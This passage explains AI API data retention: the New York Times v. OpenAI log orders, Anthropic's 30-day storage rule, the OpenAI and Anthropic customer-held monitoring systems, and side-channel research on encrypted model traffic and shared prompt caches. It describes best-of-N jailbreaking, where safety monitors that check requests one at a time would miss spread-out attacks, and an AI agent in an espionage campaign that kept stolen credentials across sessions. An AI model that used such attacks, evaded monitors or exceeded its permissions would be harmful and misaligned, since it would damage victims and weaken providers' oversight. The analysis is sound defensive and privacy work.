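The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, later asked for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search that sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. The publishers wanted the whole sample and accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, which OpenAI denied. On November 7 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it.

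Later that month, OpenAI (2025) told Stein in an objection that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers had earlier estimated that between 200 and 1,200 of the 20 million would be relevant. They had since claimed that 14 to 24 percent were relevant, the share one paper classified as "Seeking Information". OpenAI replied that this category would also include questions such as how to poach an egg.

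Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. According to the legal blog Data Privacy + Security Insider, he reasoned that conversations unrelated to the news can still bear on OpenAI's defense of fair use, which permits some copying without a license, and that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court blocked the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations because nobody had first picked out the relevant ones. Stein distinguished that case because the wiretaps recorded people secretly, while ChatGPT users gave OpenAI their text voluntarily. A firm that signs an API contract could also be said to give OpenAI its text voluntarily.

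The developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, had predicted that API customers might move to providers whose retention policies no court had overridden. It isn't publicly known how many did. Moving would have given them limited protection, because a California court had already ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records of prompts and answers in another copyright suit. Wang cited that order in her own, and OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample.

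### How far the safeguards go

Wang relied on three protections: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted its use. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) explains that de-identification removes personal details and other sensitive items such as passwords. Only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the de-identified logs. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk" (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*).

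OpenAI pointed out to the court that AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymized users in 2006, and that two New York Times reporters identified one of them. But AOL published its data for anyone to see, whereas a few lawyers and experts under a court order have much less opportunity to do harm.

De-identification protects companies less than individuals, because it mainly removes details that identify people. If OpenAI removed the names, bank details and password from the invoice agent's requests, a reader could still learn the discount, the contract clause and the rules for settling disputes. Heavier redaction can make the logs useless as evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 950 for each of the 20 million conversations, and Wang called the data unusable.

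### The 88 million and the sanctions motion

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the parties agree on how to de-identify them. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these logs interested the publishers because they came from before OpenAI filtered out recited books and articles.

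*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the 88 million as "recently discovered". OpenAI had argued that the 78 million were not a new source of data because they were copies drawn from the same conversations as the earlier sample. This is not very reassuring for customers, since a provider can copy conversations for its own analysis and a court can then order it to hand over the copies.

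In their July motion, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. They allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search large sets of conversations when it could, and that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample because it had deleted them. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI responded in court on August 14 that the publishers had mischaracterized events (Mealey's, 2026, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*).

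If the publishers are right, OpenAI disobeyed the court order by deleting some users' logs as it had promised, and those users had no way to tell whether their logs had been deleted.

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with the order for 20 million logs and that the court dismissed some of the claims in August 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the publishers were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

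No API customer's content is known to have reached the publishers. OpenAI has said that the 20 million logs include none, and the 88 million are ChatGPT conversations. As of October 2025, it had not given anyone the data stored under the preservation order. The News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI destroyed "virtually all" of its API logs. A 30-day retention limit would have had roughly that effect on logs from before the order. They also allege that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the complaint's examples of recited articles. A provider can therefore use API logs in its own defense without disclosing them to the other side.

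### Deleting later and never storing

The preservation order triggered the legal exception to OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping logs for many customers at once, few of whom could have had any connection with the Times. Customers with ZDR were not affected, because an order to preserve records normally applies only to records that exist.

Courts have occasionally ordered companies to save data they would not otherwise keep. The publishers cited *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a 2007 case in which a California court made a file-sharing site retain visitor data that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory. A similar order could in principle force a provider to start saving ZDR traffic, though the New York court did not issue one.

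A self-hosted model would have kept a firm's requests out of the case, though the firm would still have to preserve its agent's logs if it were sued itself. It would then receive the demand directly and could contest it, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them. In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise businesses to find out where prompts and outputs accumulate and to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product.

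### Data held abroad

American courts can compel companies to keep or hand over data stored in Europe. Wang's order made no exception for foreign users, though the October agreement later exempted European data. In criminal investigations, the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to answer a valid warrant for data it controls, even if the data is on a server in another country. A European firm can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but if it rents machines from an American cloud company, that company may still receive the warrant.

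### Legal advice and AI services

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege", so that talking to an AI would be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. US law protects confidential communications about legal advice between clients and their lawyers, but sharing them with outsiders can forfeit the protection.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the same New York court ruled that a fraud defendant could not withhold documents he had prepared with Claude and later sent to his lawyers. His reasons were that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, and that the lawyers had not told the defendant to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that he might have ruled differently if they had. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal magistrate judge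 in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI material under a separate rule for documents prepared for litigation.

Neither case involved a business API with a confidentiality clause. A firm using such an API would have a better argument than Heppner had. An agent that searches a company's files may also send a lawyer's memo to the provider without anyone deciding to share it. The simplest precaution is to deny the agent access to the legal department's folders.

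## The 30-day storage rule for Claude Fable 5

OpenAI stored no data from firms with zero data retention (ZDR), so it had nothing of theirs to preserve for the New York court. Anthropic made ZDR unavailable for its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, when it released them on June 9, 2026, Fable for general use and Mythos to approved partners. Using either model requires 30 days' storage of every prompt and output. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology.

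The rule also covered the many firms that buy Claude from a cloud company instead of Anthropic. The first published version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry alongside Anthropic's own API. With Bedrock and Google, the stored text stays in the cloud company's systems. The rule changed things only for organizations that had zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored the conversations of consumers and ordinary business customers.

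Those organizations had to turn storage on for a workspace, a division of their account with its own keys and settings. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that requests to Fable otherwise return an error. The change applies only to that workspace and only to later requests. A firm could therefore run one agent on Fable and keep its more sensitive agents on an older Claude model, with ZDR still in force. A firm that uses its own encryption keys for the workspace cannot turn storage off again.

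### Who may read the stored text

Under the June terms, Anthropic employees could read a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had requested it in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using software that prevented them from copying or downloading the text. A log they could not alter recorded each access.

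The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is looser in places. Human review now happens through "a controlled access path", and flagged content is given as only one example of when it can happen. The threshold for a flag is "potential harm" instead of "potential serious harm". The document no longer includes the sentence about copying and downloading, though reviewers may well work under the same restrictions as before.

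The terms for keeping text longer than 30 days also changed. In June, Anthropic made exceptions for text that was part of a safety investigation or that the law required it to keep. The first exception now covers anything its automated systems have flagged. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, still has the older wording and describes 30 days as a minimum. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* gives two years as the limit for flagged content. A false alarm about the invoice agent could therefore keep Harlow's bank details stored for much longer than a month. False alarms are probably most common at firms whose agents do legitimate security or laboratory work, since that work resembles the misuse Anthropic is looking for.

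### Attacks spread over many requests

Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), automated filters check each request separately and the provider then discards the text. Anthropic argues that checking requests separately misses attacks whose individual steps look harmless.

One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's refusals. If each variation has a 0.5 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect that the 500th attempt follows 499 similar ones.

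A record of requests also lets the provider combine weak evidence. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers send a certain kind of request twice as often as other users. One such request raises the odds that an account belongs to an attacker to about 2 in 100,000, which is too low to justify blocking it. Twenty independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to about 10 to 1. The gain is smaller in practice because real requests are not independent, and the provider gets none of it unless it can connect the requests.

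The attacks that worry Anthropic most, such as espionage by governments and data extortion, can span several accounts and many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organizations. An AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

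Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company had seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. This is a reason to monitor even customers who have no intention of misusing the model, such as a bank, because a single request from a thief with the bank's API key looks like one from the bank. The same monitoring could catch the bank's own agent if it began to act outside its instructions.

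These arguments show that a provider has to keep some information, but not that it has to keep the full text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade site CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that no system can detect behavior over time without storing some information, and that security teams have long worked with derived signals. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. Those results alone would probably reveal five hundred failed jailbreaks but might not reveal an espionage campaign, because investigators who learn of a new technique need the old text to search for earlier uses of it.

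### Microsoft, the banks and the law firms

Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, even though it sold Fable 5 to customers through Foundry. Microsoft was apparently concerned about exposing its own data, but it also develops competing models, which may have been another reason for the restriction.

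CX Today also reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. This overstates the law, because the GDPR allows a company to have a supplier store personal data if the company has a lawful basis and a suitable contract.

Customers told Anthropic about more practical obstacles. When a firm adds another company that stores its data, it has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many regulated firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They train and clear their own staff to handle it, but they cannot do the same for Anthropic's reviewers.

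Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that Anthropic had predicted in its risk report that the rule would be unpopular with ZDR customers.

The dispute is better evidence for Xu and colleagues' claim than the chatbot bans of 2023 are, because it concerned API access and the models that firms use to run agents. One customer quoted by Anthropic said that the later safeguards allowed it to use AI in regulated parts of its business where it previously could not. Anthropic chose that quotation for a product announcement, but it describes a deployment that data exposure had prevented. The effect was narrower than a ban because the same firms could still use earlier Claude models with nothing stored, so they lost only the capabilities that were new in Fable. Hosting a different model themselves would also have avoided the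 rule, but they would still have gone without Fable, which cannot be downloaded.

### Break-ins at Anthropic and at an OpenAI supplier

Stored text can also be stolen. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

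OpenAI had a comparable incident in November 2025 through Mixpanel, which tracked usage of OpenAI's website for API customers. An attacker copied some API users' names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers from Mixpanel's systems. OpenAI told customers that the attacker had not obtained prompts, responses, passwords, API keys or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

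Both incidents show that customer data can leak through an outside company's software, whatever the provider promises about its own. Neither exposed anything that an agent had sent to a model, so they are not evidence that stored prompts are easy to steal. ZDR would not have protected the affected customers, because it covers prompts and outputs but not the contact details that a provider needs for every account. A thief can use those details to write a message that tricks an employee into revealing an API key. A firm that only hosted its own model would have had no account with the provider, and so no contact details there to steal.

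### Two systems that leave the logs with the customer

OpenAI was the first to propose an alternative to the Fable rule, previewing Private Safety Processing on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's approach. On August 20, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff posted that his company was working on monitoring inside customer-owned infrastructure, according to the technology site The Stack. Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1.

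| | Fable rule of June 2026 | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; some customers can add their own | The customer can add a key that OpenAI needs to decrypt the text | The customer |
| What the automated monitor reads | Prompts and outputs from the past 30 days | Related interactions, including stored ones | A rolling window of prompts and outputs |
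| What signal leaves the monitor | A flag to Anthropic | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | A report to the customer, without prompts or outputs |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

### How OpenAI's system handles a request

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, summarizes the process in OpenAI's implementation guide. Suppose the invoice agent runs under this process. OpenAI's model reads and answers each of the ten requests as usual, while the existing filters check each exchange separately.

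A classifier might flag request 3 for further checks because it contains a database password, or a sampling policy might select it. In either case, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the firm's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the firm must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the firm has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.

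The automated monitor can later examine the record together with related ones. If it finds a pattern, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The firm receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems. If the firm appeals, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text. It may therefore have to reveal some confidential material to clear itself, but it decides which.

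Selective storage keeps less data than the Fable rule, but it may also detect fewer attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* repeats OpenAI's example of an attack split across conversations, each of which looks like ordinary research. A classifier that checks the conversations one at a time might refer none of them, so the system would store only the sampled requests. If, for illustration, the sample were 5 percent of requests, the system would store two or more steps of a 20-step attack only about 26 percent of the time. The actual detection rate depends on how many harmless-looking requests OpenAI's classifiers refer.

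### How Anthropic's system differs

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest American banks, among them Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Wells Fargo's security chief had asked for the bank to keep both the logs and the keys while Anthropic ran the detection.

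Prompts and outputs go into the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems scan a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, which Pogorelec says contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report from storage or through an API and can feed it into its existing software for tracking security alerts. If the customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in that company's environment.

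Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a firm has to turn on each one it wants. Moving the logs into its own account does not by itself rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. Storing text is unlikely to be a large expense. At about four bytes per token, the invoice agent's 97,500 tokens take up roughly 390 kilobytes, and 1,000 such investigations a day would fill about 12 gigabytes in 30 days. Staff will probably cost more, since the firm now has to investigate every alert, including the false ones. Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

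Alerting the customer makes sense when someone has stolen its API key or one of its agents has exceeded its permissions, because the customer wants to stop both. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's system deals with this by sending OpenAI a signal it can act on. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organizations, which should exclude many attackers, but an attacker inside an approved firm might have access to the alerts.

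### The text still has to be read

Both systems limit where text is stored and which people can see it, but the provider's machines still process it. The model processes everything the agent sends, and the monitor has to process some or all of it again.

Anthropic's software can still read the data it needs while the service is running, even when the customer holds the encryption key. With customer-managed encryption, Anthropic uses the customer's key to encrypt and decrypt data, and the customer's cloud provider logs each use. The customer can see when Anthropic used the key and can withdraw it, which would cut off access to the stored records.

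Customers also have to trust that the software does only what the provider describes. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that technical measures can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, proposes measures that include confidential computing, which uses hardware designed to hide data from the machine's operator during processing. The talk also lists software updates among the unsolved problems. An update to the monitor could change what it reports, so customers would need a way to check each new version.

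For a firm that already had ZDR, both systems create a new stored copy. Convective warns that the firm's access controls and retention policy have to cover this copy. The database password from request 3 could remain in the firm's cloud account for 30 days, and a court could order the firm to produce the records. A court might also decide that a provider has some control over the records if its software can read them. That question did not arise in New York because OpenAI held the logs on its own machines.

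### Exceptions and withdrawals

The exception to ZDR for suspected child sexual abuse images also applies under Private Safety Processing, because US law requires OpenAI to report such material. The exception will rarely affect an agent that handles only text. An agent that processes photographs, such as those in medical records or insurance claims, could trigger a false alarm, and OpenAI's staff would then see the image.

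OpenAI has the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer and replace it with Private Retention or Safety Retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, with no human review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI staff can read flagged content, but the company can impose this arrangement only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as a way to keep offering ZDR while some competitors required storage, but these terms also allow OpenAI to require storage for individual customers.

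Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable as a stopgap until EFS was ready, but it reserves the right to change or end that arrangement, including in response to misuse.

### What customers could use by December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on September 22. A customer has to set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements. The existing limits on which endpoints ZDR covers still apply.

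Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in November. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec reported that EFS was supported on Anthropic's own platform, the version of that platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry, which Anthropic had included in its September announcement, was still to come.

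The 30-day rule now covers versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. It has remained in force through two new releases and the suspension of Fable 5 in June. The temporary ZDR offer lists only the Fable models and is meant for a customer's internal applications. A company that sells a Claude-based agent to other businesses needs separate terms with Anthropic before it can pass ZDR on to them. A firm that qualifies for neither EFS nor the temporary offer has the same choice as in June between accepting 30 days' storage and using an older Claude model.

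## What Whisper Leak read from encrypted traffic

Zero data retention and customer-held logs limit what a provider stores, but they do not protect against an eavesdropper on the network between the customer and the provider. In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers showed that the size and timing of encrypted packets were often enough to tell whether someone had asked a chatbot about money laundering.

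### What encryption leaves visible

Connections to a model API use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the same encryption that protects ordinary websites. TLS hides the content of a message but not its length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a constant. The length reveals little if the server sends the whole answer at once. But many services stream the answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so the packet sizes follow the lengths of the tokens.

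Suppose a service adds 100 bytes to every token and streams the answer "The discount was never recorded".

| Token | The | discount | was | never | recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including the space before | 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Packet size in bytes | 103 | 109 | 104 | 106 | 109 |

The eavesdropper sees only the bottom row and subtracts 100 from each number. "Our supplier has moved premises" would give the same five numbers, so a short sequence cannot identify a sentence. A sequence of several hundred numbers fits far fewer plausible texts. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues used a language model to guess responses from such sequences. They reconstructed 27 percent of the responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents in companies.

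The timing of the traffic also reveals information, because some providers speed up their models by producing several easy tokens at once, which makes predictable text arrive in bursts.

### The money-laundering test

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) assumes an attacker who can record encrypted traffic but not decrypt or change it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. The attacker wants to identify conversations about one chosen topic.

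The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each to a model 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora and recorded the packets of every answer. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognize the topic from packet sizes, timing or both, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held back from training. They did this for 28 hosted models.

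For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier's precision, averaged across all levels of recall, was above 97 percent. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags.

Almost half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic. A classifier that catches half of these conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would be correct in 99.8 percent of its flags if the two kinds were equally common. If only about one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, it would raise 20 false alarms for every correct flag, and fewer than 5 percent of its flags would be correct. With recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision (the share of flags that are correct) at this ratio is *r / (r + 10,000f)*, so the attacker needs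 an extremely low *f*.

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio. The table gives six of the 28 models.

| Model and host | Overall score | Precision at 10% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 93.4% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 91.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
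| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 83.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 models, the projected precision was 100 percent at 20 percent recall. At that level, an attacker would miss four in five of the conversations they were looking for, but every conversation they flagged would be a correct match.

These projections of 100 percent precision are less certain than they sound. Four models share a precision of 10.5 percent at 50 percent recall, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the Quora set. If the test was that size, 100 percent means that the classifier wrongly flagged none of them. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 2,000 would get the same result about 31 percent of the time, yet at 20 percent recall fewer than 4 percent of its flags would be correct in the rare-topic case. Luck is unlikely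 to explain the result for all 17 models, but it could for some. The researchers also advise reading the projections conservatively.

The test was also easy because few random Quora questions resemble questions about money laundering, so it doesn't show whether the classifier could tell money laundering from tax evasion. But a real attacker could collect more training data, which improved the classifiers in a larger test on GPT-4o. The attacker could also watch one person over many conversations, and several flags on the same person are much stronger evidence than one.

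Whisper Leak recovers only a topic that the attacker chose in advance, not the text, so it could not have revealed Harlow's bank details or the 5 percent discount. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover the text as well. Its attacker uses the same medical or legal application as the victim, records many conversations with it, and has a language model write guesses that fit the victim's packets. On average, the guesses captured about 70 percent of the information in a conversation. However, the prompts were highly structured and covered ten known topics in each field, so there was much less to guess than in an agent's varied work.

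### Padding, batching and noise

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Overall score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each packet | 97.5% to 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Noise packets | Sends fake packets at random moments | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

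The scores for batching and noise come from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, for which the defenses were unusually ineffective. Batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test.

Even a fall from 97.5 to 92.9 percent may be enough to make the attack impractical when the topic is rare. The two models in the earlier table that scored 91 and 93 percent without padding had a projected precision of only 2.3 percent at 10 percent recall. Microsoft tested the padding on its own Azure service and concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk there, but a better classifier could make it one again.

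The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed defenses in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. Google and Anthropic were already batching tokens, probably for other reasons. Cloudflare had padded the output of its own model service since 2024, in response to Weiss's work. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used Whisper Leak in a real attack.

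According to OpenAI's reference page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, this protective padding is on by default, but developers who trust the network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

The first server that unpacks the message also removes the padding. Many firms put their own chat page in front of an API, and the software behind it often sends the tokens to the employee's browser one at a time, without padding. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues built a chatbot this way on a GPT model, a classifier identified the correct topic out of ten about 90 percent of the time.

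Microsoft also advises worried users to turn streaming off. This costs an agent little, because nobody is waiting to read its intermediate tool calls.

### The pattern of an agent's requests

Turning off streaming hides the lengths of individual words but not the pattern of an agent's work. The invoice agent makes ten requests, each containing everything before it, so at about four bytes per token they grow from 12 to 66 kilobytes. Unless the software compresses or pads the requests, an eavesdropper can count the steps and estimate how much new material each one added. The pauses between requests suggest how long each tool took. OpenAI's padding hides none of this because it applies only to the streamed answer.

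In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that tool use makes traffic easier to recognize than plain chat. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary, while an image generator pauses and then sends a large file. A classifier used such patterns to distinguish five kinds of activity with 94 percent accuracy and to identify which of 50 agents someone was using with about 87 percent accuracy. The eavesdropper in this study watched the traffic between users and agents that ran elsewhere.

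A firm that runs its own agent on a remote model exposes a different connection, between the agent and the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded this traffic for teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, database work and bug fixing. Their classifier identified the task correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, it was right 66 to 78 percent of the time, depending on how the team was organized. Without any information about size, accuracy fell to between 54 and 59 percent, so padding alone would not hide the task.

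The test conditions favored the attacker. The researchers captured the traffic on the machine where the agents ran, so it had none of the delays of a real network, and the classifier only had to choose among ten known tasks. Its accuracy fell to 52 percent when the agent teams it was trained on were organized differently from those it was tested on.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, got weaker results with more realistic agents, including Claude Code. They recorded 3,114 runs on cloud servers and tried 13 existing traffic-analysis methods. The best method was right 73 percent of the time about which of five broad kinds of work an agent was doing, while always guessing the most common kind would have been right about a third of the time. They hid the addresses of the servers the agents contacted, although a real eavesdropper could often see those addresses.

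An eavesdropper may be able to identify an agent's task before the agent finishes it. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) studied messages that agents send each other. Its classifier correctly identified which of nine types of task was under way 67 percent of the time after seeing only the first 40 percent of the exchange.

According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, an eavesdropper needs a recording point on the network path and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider, and the classifier gives only a probable answer. This would be laborious for a competitor. An internet provider or a government already has the recording point, so firms that operate under hostile surveillance have more reason to worry than most.

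### Prompt caches shared between customers

An attacker can use a second side channel with only an account at the same provider, without access to the victim's network. It relies on prompt caching, which makes the first token arrive sooner when the opening of a prompt is already cached. If all customers share one cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening.

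In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. An account in a different organization then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent and measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts. Since nobody else would send the same random letters, a consistent difference meant that the two accounts shared a cache.

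Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers and caches shared between customers at seven: OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected only a model that turns text into numerical summaries for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organization, as their documentation stated. After Gu and colleagues reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as separating customers' caches or documenting their policies. OpenAI fixed the affected model before the paper came out.

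An attacker can use this method to confirm a guess but would struggle to read an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues considered guessing a prompt one token at a time, but they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each attempt also caches the attacker's own guess, which spoils the next measurement. Someone with a copy of the invoice agent's standing instructions could perhaps confirm that a customer was using them. Harlow's details come later in the prompt, after text that the attacker would have to match exactly.

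Most providers now separate caches by account or organization, but an intermediary might undo this. OpenRouter forwards requests to many providers and uses its own credentials for all its customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether those customers end up sharing a cache as a result.

### What self-hosting removes

A firm that runs the model on its own machines shares no cache with other companies. Its employees may still share one, so one of them could test whether a colleague had sent a prompt with a particular opening. The firm can prevent this by giving each user a separate cache, but it then loses some of the saving from caching.

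Self-hosting stops outsiders from watching the packets only if the traffic stays on a network they cannot observe. If employees connect from a hotel, or the server is in a rented data center, the same revealing packets cross other people's networks. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded all their traffic from open models on their own machines. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tested an open model they hosted themselves, and their classifier picked the right one of ten topics between 85 and 92 percent of the time. A firm that hosts its own model also has to add its own padding, which common chat software does not support. A virtual private network (VPN) hides which server an employee is using but does not necessarily hide the sizes and timing of the packets.

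A web-browsing agent can expose more to an eavesdropper when it runs locally. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that such agents visit 70 to 140 web domains per question. The researchers used the domains and the timing of the visits to recover over 73 percent of what the prompt asked for and the subject knowledge in it, by their own measure of similarity. If a remote provider does the browsing, an eavesdropper near the firm sees only the connection to the provider.

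Li and colleagues observed that Claude Code runs web searches on the model's servers but fetches individual pages from the user's machine, so even an agent on a closed API reveals some of the sites it visits. Jeong and colleagues limited the range of sites and added decoy searches, which made the attack 29 percent less effective on average and barely affected the agents' work.

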